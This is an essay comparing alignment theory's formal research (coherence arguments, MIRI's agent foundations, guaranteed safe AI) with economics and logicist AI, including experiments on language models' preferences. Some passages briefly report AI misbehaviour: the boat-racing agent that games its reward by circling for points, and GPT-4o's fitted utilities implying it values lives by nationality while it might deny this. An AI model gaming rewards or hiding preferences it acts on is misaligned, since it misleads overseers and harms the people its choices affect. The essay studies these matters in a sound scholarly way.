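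Thornley's claim that no utility function represents this agent is compatible with Shah's claim that one always exists, because Thornley is discussing preferences between things like eggs and albums, while Shah is discussing behaviour over whole histories. Someone who watched the agent swap the egg and the dollar for the album, and then keep the album, would see nothing unusual, because an agent that valued the album more would do the same. An observer could detect the gap in the agent's preferences only by running several copies of it. One copy might choose the album over the egg and a dollar, while another, offered only the egg or the album, might choose the egg. No utility function over these items allows both choices if an extra dollar is always an improvement.

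Incomplete preferences also cause trouble under uncertainty. Suppose a coin toss has put the egg in one of two boxes and the album in the other, and someone adds a dollar to the left box. The left box now seems the better choice, because each box was equally likely to contain either prize. But however the coin landed, the agent doesn't prefer what is in the left box to what is in the right one. In *Opaque Sweetening and Transitivity*, Doody considers the principle that you should not prefer one option to another that never does worse. He argues that any plausible decision theory for incomplete preferences that obeys this principle will violate transitivity. Thornley's proof assumes transitivity, so if Doody is right, an agent protected by Thornley's rule must reject the principle.

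Other critics reach conclusions similar to Thornley's. The philosopher Adam Bales concluded in 2023 that the argument from exploitation fails. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that expected utility theory is neither necessary nor sufficient for rational agency, and that analyses based on it are "only weakly informative about AI behavior". They suggest studying a system's mechanisms, or the economic and evolutionary pressures on it.

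Yudkowsky's reply to Shah relies on training instead of a theorem. If developers reward a system for its results, strategies that go round in circles will score badly, and training will remove them. Shah agrees that nobody would deliberately build the twitching robot, but points out that this is a fact about the people who build AI systems and not a consequence of the mathematics. Grace takes a middle position, arguing that the coherence arguments may still give a system a reason to avoid behaviour that they permit. For example, a system that mostly cares about results but has a few circular preferences would have a reason to get rid of them once it noticed that they made its results worse.

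The reply about training is convincing for agents that waste money, but weaker for Thornley's agent, which never accepts an avoidable loss, so training has nothing to penalize. Training might still produce complete preferences, because a reward function assigns a number to every outcome it covers. Experiments are needed to find out whether it does, and whether those preferences extend to situations outside training.

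### Mazeika and colleagues' experiment

*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known experiment. The researchers wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property, and asked 23 language models which of two outcomes they would prefer. The models had to answer "A" or "B". The researchers presented each pair in both orders and combined the answers. Because they fixed the list of outcomes in advance, the answers could have failed to fit any utility function.

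The researchers assumed that the utility of each outcome x varies randomly around an average μ(x) with variance σ²(x). The probability of choosing x over y is then

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. If the averages differ by 1 and both variances are 0.5, this is Φ(1), or 84 per cent.

This formula predicted choices the researchers had held back more accurately for more capable models. In the largest models, cycles like the one in the money pump occurred in less than 1 per cent of sampled triples. Random choice would have produced cycles in a quarter of them. The utilities that larger models assigned to gambles were also closer to the average utility of the possible results. In open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest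 fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time.

Some of the preferences were disturbing. The utilities fitted to GPT-4o implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, although a model might deny valuing one nationality above another if asked directly.

The experiment is good evidence that larger models' answers are not a random collection of opinions. It is weaker evidence for completeness, because the models could answer only "A" or "B" and so could not report a preferential gap. The researchers took greater decisiveness as a sign of completeness, but Thornley points out that an agent forced to choose may choose arbitrarily.

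### Wording, order and indifference

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, found that models' stated values depend heavily on how the question is presented. They gave five leading models 180 questions from international opinion surveys, and varied whether the answer options ran from high to low or from low to high, and whether the model had to reply with a number or in words. These changes often moved the average answer by more than the standard deviation between countries, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1.

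Mazeika and colleagues accounted for the order of options by averaging over it, but averaging can also hide the effect of order. A model that always answered "A" would choose each outcome half the time, so it would look indifferent between them all.

Khan and colleagues also report that broad findings from Mazeika's experiment did not replicate when a model could answer that it was indifferent. This supports the worry that forced choices create or at least exaggerate preferences. But developers train models to sound impartial, so a model might choose "indifferent" to avoid a sensitive question while still favouring one side in its other answers.

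A related problem affects systems that use a language model to stand in for a person. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) gives a model a description of someone's preferences and tests whether its judgements fit a single set of dollar values. If the model values one item at $5 more than a second, and the second at $5 more than a third, it should value the first at $10 more than the third. The model's judgements were not consistent in this way. Even if they had been, they might not have matched the person's actual preferences.

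### Do better outcomes win more often?

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested Mazeika's claim more directly. If a model chooses an outcome over some alternative, it should also choose an improved version of that outcome over the same alternative. They took outcomes from Mazeika's list and wrote three better and three worse versions of each, which left 100 seven-step "ladders" after checks. They had models choose between each step and each of 30 fixed statements, 20 times per pair. A model passed on a ladder and statement if its rate of choosing the ladder's outcome never fell as the outcome improved.

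Across 16 model configurations, the average pass rate was 59.5 per cent. When the models compared two steps of the same ladder directly, they chose the better one 97.3 per cent of the time, but their choices didn't reliably reflect that ranking when they compared a step with something else.

| Model | Pass rate without reasoning | Pass rate with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
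| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| GLM-4.5-Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |

The largest GPT-5.4 model did worse than the medium-sized one, with or without reasoning, which counts against the claim that coherence rises steadily with scale. Reasoning before answering helped most of these models, especially the smallest, but GLM-4.5-Hybrid did worse with it.

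The test is strict because a single small dip means failure. If each of the six steps up a ladder went the right way 92 per cent of the time, independently of the others, the pass rate would be about 61 per cent. The curves mostly rose, so the results are compatible with a rough utility function plus some errors. The test is lenient in one way, since a model passes if its choices don't change at all. This is partly why Claude Opus 4.6, whose average curve was nearly flat, had the highest pass rate.

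Some failures might also reflect preferential gaps. A model that finds two outcomes incomparable may still have no preference between them after one is slightly improved. Ajayi and colleagues observed that models usually gave nearly the same answer in all 20 trials, whereas arbitrary choices might be expected to vary. But they had set the models to answer with minimal randomness, so even an arbitrary choice could have been the same each time.

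### Whether fitted utilities motivate anything

A utility function that predicts a model's answers to survey questions might not predict anything else the model does. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) first repeated the basic finding with seven models, whose fitted utilities predicted an average of 94.4 per cent of held-back choices. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts and reports on technical incidents, and to translate from Chinese. The prompt said that if the model's work was judged the best, a sponsor would fund a certain outcome, which the model had ranked high in one version of the prompt and low in the other. Panels of other models compared the work without knowing which version had produced it.

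| Difference between the two prompts | How often the first produced better work |
|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome or low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| Instruction to try hard or no such instruction | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer or "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome or no stated outcome | 40.5% |

Zhou and Ackerman left ties out of these percentages. The difference between high-ranked and low-ranked outcomes was not statistically significant for any of the 28 combinations of model and task, but telling the models to try hard made a significant difference in 25. The judges could therefore detect better work when models produced it. The confidence interval for the main result runs from 48.7 to 53.6 per cent, which rules out a large average effect on these tasks.

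The models may not have believed a sponsor would fund anything. But they did worse work when success would fund something harmful, so they did not ignore stated consequences altogether. Developers train models to avoid helping with harm, which could explain this response without any general tendency to maximize utility. Zhou and Ackerman also mention a 2026 study by Slama and colleagues, in which models' preferences matched the advice they gave about donations and the requests they refused. Those preferences had mixed or no effects on how well the models performed tasks.

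## Alignment theory's formal programmes compared with the two precedents

The coherence arguments rely on mathematics that economists had already worked out. Most other mathematical work in alignment theory starts from what that mathematics leaves out. Much of this other work came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that turned to full-time technical research in 2013.

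### Starting with unlimited computing power

In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) set out MIRI's research agenda. They wanted a theory of how a highly reliable agent should reason, and they wanted it before anyone built a machine more intelligent than people. MIRI (2015) chose problems by asking what researchers would still be unable to solve if alignment were far easier.

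Assuming unlimited computing power separates problems that are merely slow to compute from problems nobody knows how to solve. For example, nobody knew how to write a program whose only goal was to make as much diamond as possible, even for an arbitrarily fast computer. Hutter's ideal agent, AIXI, would not help, because it never examines the inner workings of the programs that might be its environment. A diamond maker would have to examine them to find the carbon atoms, and to keep finding them after it learned that atoms consist of smaller particles.

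MIRI's favourite precedent was chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play it, because no move necessarily follows from the one before. In 1950 Claude Shannon described how a computer could, in principle, play perfectly by searching the tree of all possible continuations. No computer could finish that search, but practical chess programs still use trees and backtracking.

MIRI also had a reason for not relying on tests, which is that a system can pass them in the laboratory and fail when its surroundings change. In 2002 Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used an evolutionary algorithm to design an oscillating circuit. The algorithm instead turned the tracks on the circuit board into a radio that picked up a signal from a nearby computer. Such a circuit would fail if someone moved the computer.

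The argument from precedent is weaker, because MIRI's examples (Shannon, Turing, Kolmogorov) are all successes. McCarthy and Hayes had also put off the question of how a program would find its answers, with poor results. Shannon and Kolmogorov knew what their theories had to reproduce, but researchers on agency have not agreed on what theirs should reproduce. Soares and Fallenstein acknowledged that early work might prove irrelevant, but thought it riskier to make no preparations.

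### Logical induction

The best-known theorem from this agenda concerns uncertainty about mathematics. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, that fact follows from the axioms of arithmetic, so standard probability theory requires a reasoner to be as sure of it as of 1 + 1 = 2, even if nobody has calculated the digit.

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen et al., 2016) treats a reasoner's probabilities as prices. A share in a sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true, so a price of 50 cents means a probability of one half. The reasoner sets these prices while a slow process proves theorems one after another. It is a "logical inductor" if no trader with an efficient strategy can make unlimited profits by trading at its prices while risking only a limited amount.

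Several results follow from this condition. Suppose the price of a share in some sentence fell below 40 cents and rose above 60 cents infinitely often. A trader who never held more than one share could buy low and sell high, gaining at least 20 cents each time, so the total profit would grow without limit. A logical inductor's prices rule out such a trader, so the price of every sentence must eventually settle. The inductor's probability that a distant digit of π is a 7 will also eventually be about 10 per cent, if no efficient method can predict the digits.

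To construct a logical inductor, Garrabrant and colleagues pool all the efficient traders, with a budget for each, and find prices at which the pool can gain almost nothing that day. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that such prices exist. It is applied to a rule that raises the price of any share the pool would buy and lowers the price of any it would sell, within the limits of $0 and $1. At a fixed point, for each share, either the pool does not trade it or its price has hit a limit, and nobody can profit by buying at $1 or selling at $0. Arrow and Debreu's fictitious price-setter worked in much the same way.

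Garrabrant and colleagues call the result "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". They also prove that nobody can compute how long a logical inductor takes to learn. Suppose you could calculate, for any sentence and any threshold below $1, a day after which the sentence's price always stays above the threshold if the sentence is provable. The price of an unprovable sentence settles below $1, so it would be below some threshold after the day calculated for it. By searching for a proof and for such a price at the same time, you could find out whether any given sentence is provable, which no program can do in general.

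We can therefore infer little about prices on any particular day from theorems about where prices end up. Romer made a similar objection to Lucas and Moll's growth model, but Garrabrant and colleagues state the limitation themselves.

### Embedded agency

AIXI is separate from its world, like someone playing a video game. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) examines what changes when the agent is part of the world. Such an agent is too small to hold a complete model of its surroundings, which was also Savage's reason for using small worlds. The world may contain copies of the agent, and the agent can modify itself.

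Even choosing between a $5 note and a $10 note becomes difficult for an agent that knows its own program. The program searches for a proof that taking the $5 pays more. If it finds one, the agent takes the $5, and otherwise it takes the $10. A proof of the sentence "if I take the $5 I get $5, and if I take the $10 I get nothing" would therefore make the agent take the $5.

1. If this sentence had a proof, the agent would find it and take the $5.
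2. The sentence would then be true. The second half would hold because, in logic, "if A then B" is true whenever A is false, and the agent does not take the $10.
3. So the agent can prove that if the sentence is provable, it is true. By Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in logic, any sentence with this property is provable.

Given enough time, the agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

The problem remains when probability replaces logic. An agent that is certain to take the $5 gives taking the $10 a probability of zero, and its formula for the value of taking the $10 becomes 0/0. The problem is therefore less an artefact of the formalism than the 960 frame axioms were. An ordinary program avoids it by comparing the two amounts without predicting its own choice.

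Demski and Garrabrant compare their work to science rather than engineering. They do not expect real systems to fail from being "bad at counterfactuals", but they hope that clearer concepts will help the people who later build powerful systems. This is a reasonable defence of basic research, but it makes it hard to say what evidence would show that they had picked the wrong problems.

Research on embedded agents continues. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) examines a version of AIXI that predicts its own actions by the same rules as its observations. People had usually assumed that this design would fail, but had not proved it. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) defines an agent that is part of the universe it models and treats its own actions as evidence about that universe, with the aim of understanding several learning agents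 that interact.

### Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda

Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who has worked with MIRI, wants guarantees about agents that learn. These are usually bounds on regret, which is how much less an agent earns than the best available strategy would have. Suppose one slot machine pays $1 with probability 0.6 and another with probability 0.4. An agent that plays each 100 times and then stays with the better one will usually have a total regret of about $20, so its regret per play shrinks towards zero as it keeps playing.

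The guarantee no longer holds if one wrong pull could permanently break both machines. Kosoy calls such actions traps and has proved a bound for agents that can hand some decisions to an adviser who avoids them.

Kosoy's other main result, developed with Alexander Appel from 2020, is infra-Bayesianism, a theory for agents whose hypotheses don't include a full description of the real world. Such an agent uses a set of probabilities and picks the action with the best worst case. Suppose a bet wins $10 if a machine works and loses $5 if it doesn't, and the chance that it works is somewhere between 0.3 and 0.7. The worst case is 0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 5 = −$0.50, so the agent declines. An agent with a single probability of 0.5 would expect to gain $2.50 and accept.

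The economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler had proposed this rule in 1989. So when the original model of the agent, which came from economics, did not fit, Kosoy replaced it with another from the same field.

### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and colleagues, including Russell and Omohundro, proposes an engineering approach with three parts: a mathematical model of the world, a specification of what counts as safe, and a verifier that checks a proof that the AI system meets the specification. The proof might show that the chance of a chemical plant overheating in a given year is below one in a million.

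The idealization is in the world model, because the guarantee covers only what the model includes. If Dennett's first robot had used a model without a bomb in it, a verifier could have approved its plan to pull out the wagon. The paper defines a family of approaches and argues that they are feasible, but it does not yet have a result equivalent to a theorem. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency is funding work of this kind through its Safeguarded AI programme, which began with £59 million and Dalrymple as its director.

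### Open Philanthropy's review

In 2016 Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety research, reviewed five of MIRI's recent results with help from eight outside academics and four technical advisers. Two of the advisers, Dario Amodei and Christopher Olah, later helped found Anthropic. Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made limited progress and that its agenda had little potential to reduce risk compared with other research it might fund. The advisers agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning produced transformative AI within 20 years. They compared the total output to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years.

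Open Philanthropy described weaknesses in the review. It had asked for work by newer staff, and no outside academic saw the logical induction result, which was still unpublished. MIRI had predicted that reviewers would be unimpressed whether or not it had made progress. That may have been correct, but it also meant that MIRI could learn very little from a bad review.

Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 anyway, which MIRI (2016) called its largest grant to date. A year later, a respected machine learning researcher wrote a very positive review of logical induction. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* (2017) gives this review as a main reason for a new grant of $3.75 million over three years, although most of the advisers' opinions still left Open Philanthropy sceptical.

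Daniel Dewey, who had spent about 100 hours on the first review, said in 2017 that he saw about a 10 per cent chance that this kind of research would be very helpful. He knew of no case in which a complete set of axioms for an AI system had helped anyone predict or fix a real system's behaviour, and he thought that training systems to reason in ways people approve of looked more promising. Nate Soares, MIRI's director, replied that basic theory mostly helps by showing which tools suit a problem, as probability theory does in machine learning. He also compared early design mistakes to the way the C programming language marks the end of a piece of text, a small 1970s decision that still causes security flaws.

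Developers went on to build the most capable systems with deep learning, and they train those systems partly on human approval, so the reviewers have so far been right about applicability. Soares's argument was mainly about a separate question, whether that training is reliable enough.

### Momentum, fitness and mathiness

According to *Something like realism about rationality*, a wiki page on the dispute, Richard Ngo introduced the phrase "realism about rationality" in 2018 for the view that intelligence is more like momentum than evolutionary fitness. Momentum is mass times velocity, and physicists can prove theorems about it. Nobody can write a simple formula that derives an organism's fitness from its traits, because fitness depends on the whole organism and its surroundings. Ngo suspected that intelligence was equally messy.

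The comparison is less damaging to theorists than it looks. Population geneticists have a successful mathematical theory in which fitness is just a number attached to each type of organism, much as Debreu left "commodity" undefined. It works because biologists can measure fitness by counting offspring. Alignment theorists have no comparable way to measure agency. Ngo has since changed his mind and now largely accepts the view he was criticizing.

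Lipton and Steinhardt applied Romer's term "mathiness" to machine learning in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (2018). Steinhardt had been another of Open Philanthropy's four advisers. Their examples include the paper that introduced Adam, a popular method for training neural networks. That paper contained a convergence theorem for convex problems, but people mainly use Adam on non-convex problems, and the proof later turned out to be wrong. They also criticized an equation in Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* that treats intelligence and "optimization power" as single quantities.

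Lipton and Steinhardt considered the objection that a fast, untidy field may learn more than a careful one. A famous 2012 paper on image recognition combined several techniques without testing them separately, and some proved unnecessary, but the results were too important to delay. The example of the Adam optimizer also suggests that a bad theorem does little harm when thousands of people test the method every day. Testing would not limit the harm in the same way if the theorem were meant to provide confidence where testing can't.

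"Logical Induction" defines its terms exactly and states its main limitations in its introduction, so the charge of mathiness doesn't fit it. MIRI's critics had in mind something closer to Leontief's complaint that precise conclusions may be irrelevant.

### MIRI's change of strategy

MIRI had already added a second agenda, on machine learning, in May 2016. In January 2024 it announced that it would put public communication and policy ahead of technical research, because its leaders thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time. Its agent foundations team left later that year to work independently. In September 2025 Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues for an international halt to the development of superintelligent AI.

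MIRI's leaders concluded that AI was advancing too fast for the programme; they did not announce that a theorem or an experiment had refuted it. Researchers elsewhere have carried on in small groups. In *Agent foundations*, one of them, Alex Altair (2025), described the field as neither quite mathematics nor quite science, and found it hard to see how experiments would be relevant to it. A critic replied that string theory had cut itself off from evidence in the same way. Altair answered that the goal was a theory that makes testable predictions about current and near-future systems.

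Public money has become more important. Safeguarded AI is one example, and another is the £15 million fund for alignment research that Britain's AI Security Institute announced in 2025. The fund was open to mathematicians and theoretical computer scientists as well as experimenters.

### Did alignment theory have the power to do similar harm?

Formal economists could decide who got a job. Defenders of alignment theory can argue that its theorists never had that power, so its mathematics did little harm even if it was premature.

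By most measures, MIRI's formal programme was smaller than the two precedents. Pure theory made up 58 per cent of articles in three leading economics journals in 1983. MIRI had three researchers in 2015 and a budget of about $2 million a year in 2016. Open Philanthropy's grants to MIRI in 2016, 2017, 2019 and 2020 total $14.6 million, including $2.65 million in 2019 and $7.7 million in 2020. That total is about 7 per cent of Liu's estimate of Cyc's cost. But MIRI's share of alignment research was much larger than its share of AI research, because few other people worked on alignment full-time before 2016.

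MIRI also had no control over training or hiring elsewhere. It was outside mainstream academia, and most AI students could ignore it without risk to their careers. In economics, theorists judged other theorists, whereas much of MIRI's money depended on the opinions of machine learning researchers who did different work. But in both fields few people could judge the mathematics, so those few had a lot of influence. One favourable review helped raise Open Philanthropy's support for MIRI from $500,000 to $1.25 million a year.

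The agenda lasted about ten years at MIRI, whereas general equilibrium theory and logicism were each leading programmes for roughly thirty. Unlike McCarthy, MIRI's leaders gave up a programme they had started themselves, which was unusual in both precedents.

There is little sign that the formal work displaced experiments. In 2014 no AI system was capable enough for most of the experiments that alignment researchers now run, and experimental work grew quickly once better systems existed. Paul Christiano, who had collaborated with MIRI and was more optimistic about its research than Open Philanthropy's other advisers, helped to develop reinforcement learning from human feedback in 2017. Without the agenda, some able people might have moved to experiments sooner, but nobody has estimated how many. The habit of describing AI systems as utility maximizers spread widely, but mainstream AI had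 adopted it from economics long before MIRI published its agenda.

So the defence holds for MIRI against the charge of crowding out better work, but not against the charge of irrelevance, because a small institute can produce irrelevant theorems just as a large profession can.

The defence may not hold for guaranteed safe AI. That programme began with far more money than MIRI ever had in a year, and *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* argues that, above some level of risk or capability, developers should have to demonstrate that their systems are safe. If governments required the kind of proof it describes, the people who chose the world models and specifications would decide which systems could be sold. Formal economists never had that much power over industry, and a framework written into law would be harder to revise than one that only affects academic careers.

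## Describing an economy and designing a machine

General equilibrium theorists wanted to explain existing economies, so any assumption that real consumers or firms violated was a potential fault in the theory. Alignment theorists want to specify machines to be built. If they assume that an agent has transitive preferences and a machine turns out to have circular ones, engineers can try to change the machine and keep the theory. Defenders of alignment theory can therefore argue that the economists' experience is a poor guide, because designers can make machines fit the theory's assumptions.

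### Simon on designed things

Herbert Simon, who had rejected the economists' model of choice in 1955, later asked what a science of designed things would look like. In *The Sciences of the Artificial*, Simon (1996) writes that engineers are concerned with "how things ought to be", while natural scientists study how things are. He treats a designed thing as a meeting point between its inner environment (its materials and how they fit together) and its outer environment (its surroundings). A sundial, for example, tells the time in Phoenix but not during the Arctic winter, and a ship's clock has to keep time while the ship rolls.

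When a design works well, people can predict what it will do from its purpose and surroundings, without knowing what is inside. A weight-driven clock and a battery-driven clock show the same time. Economists likewise predict how a profit-maximizing firm will respond to a sales tax without studying how its managers make decisions. But no design adapts perfectly, and under enough strain the limits of its inner environment affect its behavior. Drivers can treat a bridge as a level surface, and they learn about its materials only when someone overloads it.

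Simon's distinction supports half of the defence. Designers choose the inner environment, within the limits of what they know how to build, whereas economists have to take consumers as they find them. But designers usually can't choose the outer environment. For example, if a clockmaker assumes that the sea will be calm, building the clock well won't make that assumption true.

### Do machines fit the theory better than people?

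In *On AI, Markets and Machine Learning*, Parkes (2017) calls AI "fundamentally constructive" because researchers get to ask how a system should make decisions. He and Wellman had already predicted that machines would fit the economists' theory of rationality better than people do. He qualified this in Harvard SEAS's *The unintended consequences of rationality*, saying he expected machines to still fall short of full rationality because some problems are too hard to solve optimally. By 2015, researchers had essentially solved one restricted, two-player form of poker, but it had taken decades.

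Economists can test the prediction by asking a person or a machine to divide a budget between goods at many prices, then checking whether any utility function fits the choices. *GARP-EFM* (Aguiar and Kashaev, 2026) analysed an earlier experiment in which 154 people each made 50 such choices among three goods. Only 20 were fully consistent. The average score on a standard index was 0.87, where 1 means no contradictions. A score of 0.87 means the contradictions disappear if the tester counts a bundle as rejected only when it would have cost at most 87 per cent of the budget.

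Language models have done better on some tests of this kind. The economist Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, cites a 2023 study in which GPT-3.5 scored above 0.997 on average, higher than people in comparable experiments. That study used only two goods and fewer budgets, which leaves less room for contradictions, so its figure isn't directly comparable with 0.87. But according to Andrews, *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) found widespread violations of the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, though fewer when the models reasoned at greater length. Another study Andrews cites found that models became much less consistent when prompted to act as a specialist, such as a biotechnology expert.

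Parkes and Wellman were right about some models on some tasks, but researchers had to find this out by experiment, as they do with people. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) likewise notes that its axioms are not "mechanical consequences of the architecture". *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports that the results of such tests vary with the prompt, model, version and subject.

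Andrews proposes to bring the assumption closer to true by having developers penalize a model during training whenever its answers violate the axioms. Suppose a model gives a 0.6 chance of rain tomorrow and a 0.5 chance of no rain. At those odds it should pay 30 cents for a ticket worth 50 cents if it rains, and 25 cents for a ticket worth 50 cents if it doesn't. It would pay 55 cents for the two tickets and be certain to get back only 50. That is a loss of 5 cents on total stakes of $1, so the penalty is 0.05. If the model lowers its second answer to 0.4, no set of bets guarantees a loss and the penalty is zero.

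A developer can calculate this penalty without knowing whether it rained, so a model that gives a 0.9 chance of rain in the Sahara and a 0.1 chance of no rain receives no penalty. Andrews stresses that a model can satisfy every axiom and still have terrible beliefs and goals. A perfect score also covers only the answers the developer collected, not what the model would do elsewhere. Andrews suggests checking consistency within one assigned role at a time, since it isn't clear that a model should give the same probabilities in different roles. A developer therefore has to decide what counts as a single agent before applying the axioms. Aguiar and Kashaev also worry that such a penalty may affect training in unexpected ways.

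### Matching doctors to hospitals

Economists have their own design science, called market design. Alvin Roth, who helped found it, compares it to building bridges. The basic physics, which assumes rigid beams and no force but gravity, is elegant, but a bridge designer also has to deal with metal, soil and wind. *The Economist as Engineer* (Roth 2002) draws mainly on his redesign of the system that matches new American doctors with their first hospital jobs.

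By the 1940s, hospitals were competing so hard for students that they hired them two years before graduation, when neither side knew much about the other. In the early 1950s the profession set up a clearinghouse. Students and hospitals ranked each other, and a fixed procedure turned the rankings into job assignments. David Gale and Lloyd Shapley published an equivalent procedure in 1962. In the version where students apply, it works like this:

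1. Each student applies to their first choice.
2. Each hospital provisionally keeps its favourite applicants, up to the number of places it has, and rejects the rest.
3. Each rejected student applies to their next choice. Hospitals compare the new applicants with those they are keeping, and again reject the ones they have no room for.
4. The process ends when no rejected student has anywhere left to apply.

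The result is stable, which means that no student and hospital would both rather have each other than what they got. If a student prefers another hospital, they must already have applied there, and that hospital rejected them for people it ranked higher. It has only improved its selection since then.

Theorists proved that simple markets like this always have a stable matching. When students apply, each gets the best job they could have in any stable matching, and none can gain by submitting a false ranking. The same students find jobs in every stable matching.

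Stability mattered in practice. Roth lists eight clearinghouse procedures for new doctors in various parts of Britain. The two stable ones survived, while four of the six unstable ones did not. The regions differed in other ways too, so John Kagel and Roth compared a stable procedure from Edinburgh with an unstable one from Newcastle in a laboratory, keeping everything else the same. Participants gradually stopped hiring early under the Edinburgh procedure but not under the Newcastle one.

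The American market was not simple, because about 1,000 of its more than 20,000 applicants each year belonged to couples who wanted two jobs together. When a market includes couples, a stable matching may not exist. Suppose two hospitals, North and South, have one place each. Ann and Ben are a couple and will accept only North for Ann and South for Ben. Sam, who is single, prefers North but would take South. North prefers Ann to Sam, and South prefers Sam to Ben.

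- If the couple have both jobs, South would rather have Sam, who has nothing, so Sam replaces Ben and the couple leave.
- If Sam is at South and North is empty, Sam moves to North.
- If Sam is at North and South is empty, North would rather have Ann, so the couple take both jobs again.

None of the other conclusions about simple markets is guaranteed to hold in more complex ones either. In the mid-1990s, medical students began to suspect that the clearinghouse matching them to hospitals favoured the hospitals, and that they could gain by misreporting their preferences. It hired Roth to design a new procedure. *The Redesign of the Matching Market for American Physicians*, by Roth and Peranson, reports that none of the existing theorems applied directly, although many of the counterexamples did, so the theory showed which problems could occur but not how often they would.

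They designed a procedure that starts with students' applications and handles single people before couples. If a couple's withdrawal leaves a hospital wanting someone it has already rejected, the procedure goes back and repairs the match. They ran it on the rankings submitted in five earlier years and compared the results with those of a procedure in which hospitals made the offers.

| Year | Applicants | Members of couples | Applicants whose result differed | Of these, better off when students apply |
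|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1987 | 20,071 | 694 | 20 | 12 |
| 1993 | 20,916 | 854 | 16 | 16 |
| 1994 | 22,353 | 892 | 20 | 11 |
| 1995 | 22,937 | 998 | 14 | 14 |
| 1996 | 24,749 | 1,008 | 21 | 12 |

In a simple market, all 91 affected applicants would have done better when students apply. In the real market, 26 of them did worse, so the theorem's conclusion was false, but only for those 26 out of about 111,000 people. The new procedure also found a stable matching every time, and changing the order in which it handled applicants affected about one match in 10,000.

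The submitted rankings might have been misleading if students had already learned to misreport their preferences, so Roth and Peranson simulated markets in which they knew everyone's true preferences. When preferences were unrelated and students ranked more hospitals as the market grew, over 90 per cent of students in a market of 500 had different jobs in different stable matchings. When each student ranked only a fixed number of hospitals, that share shrank as the market grew. Real students rank only places that have interviewed them, usually fewer than 15. The clearinghouse adopted the new procedure in 1997 and first used it the following year.

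This is a good case for abstract theory. Gale and Shapley's model left out couples, but its concept of stability guided a successful design more than thirty years later. The theory deserves less credit for the original clearinghouse, since the medical profession had developed an equivalent procedure without it by 1951.

The case also shows the limits of what a designer can make true by construction. A computer carries out the clearinghouse's rules exactly. But Roth couldn't control how many applicants would be married or how many interviews they would attend, and the success of the design depended on both. He warned that the results could change if electronic communication let students apply to a much larger share of hospitals.

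### What designers still have to describe

Logicist AI was also a design programme, and it failed to produce machines with common sense. Logicists could choose how their programs reasoned, but not how fast general deduction ran or which facts about cars, cups and glue the programs needed. Logic did better in software verification, where people had also designed the surroundings. Freedom to design a machine therefore helps most when the designers also control its surroundings, and they will not control them if the machine has to work among people.

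Developers of current AI systems have less control over the inner environment than the logicists had. They choose the data, the training method and the rewards, then test the result to find out what they have made. Someone who assumes that a trained model maximizes expected utility is describing an existing system, much as an economist describes consumers. Simon's overloaded bridge suggests that easy tests will reveal little about a system's inner environment. Unlike economists, developers can run the same model thousands of times, examine its internal workings, and train it again if they dislike the result. This helps them find and correct false assumptions, but they still have to worry about making them.

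Even a machine that met its specification exactly would need a correct account of what people want. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares a machine's reward function to an employment contract. An ideal contract would state what the worker receives for every action in every circumstance. Economists and lawyers have long known that nobody can write one, because people can't foresee everything and courts can't verify everything that matters. The paper concludes that mistakes in reward functions are likewise "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable". For example, OpenAI once rewarded a system for scoring points in a boat-racing game, and the system learned to go round in circles hitting targets without finishing the race.

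In another of their examples, a worker is paid for each box carried across a room, and a vase later appears in the way. The contract doesn't mention vases, but the worker walks around it because law and custom fill the gap. Someone who broke the vase would expect to pay for it, lose the job or feel ashamed. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes would knock it over. A rule against breaking things would not be enough, because the boxes might hold medical equipment that patients need urgently enough to justify breaking the vase. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think a machine must be able to work out what a community would condemn in each situation, and give that weight in its decisions. Language models have since learned a great deal about such norms from text. This helps much more with working out the norms than with giving them weight, because a system can predict that people would object to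 an action and still take it.

The comparison with contracts also gives a reason to be wary of partial formalization. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991 that rewarding the easily measured part of a job can worsen performance of the job as a whole. A school that pays teachers for test scores will get more test preparation and less of the teaching that tests don't capture, so a fixed salary may be better. Similarly, a machine given a precise specification of the part of human welfare that theorists know how to formalize could neglect the rest.

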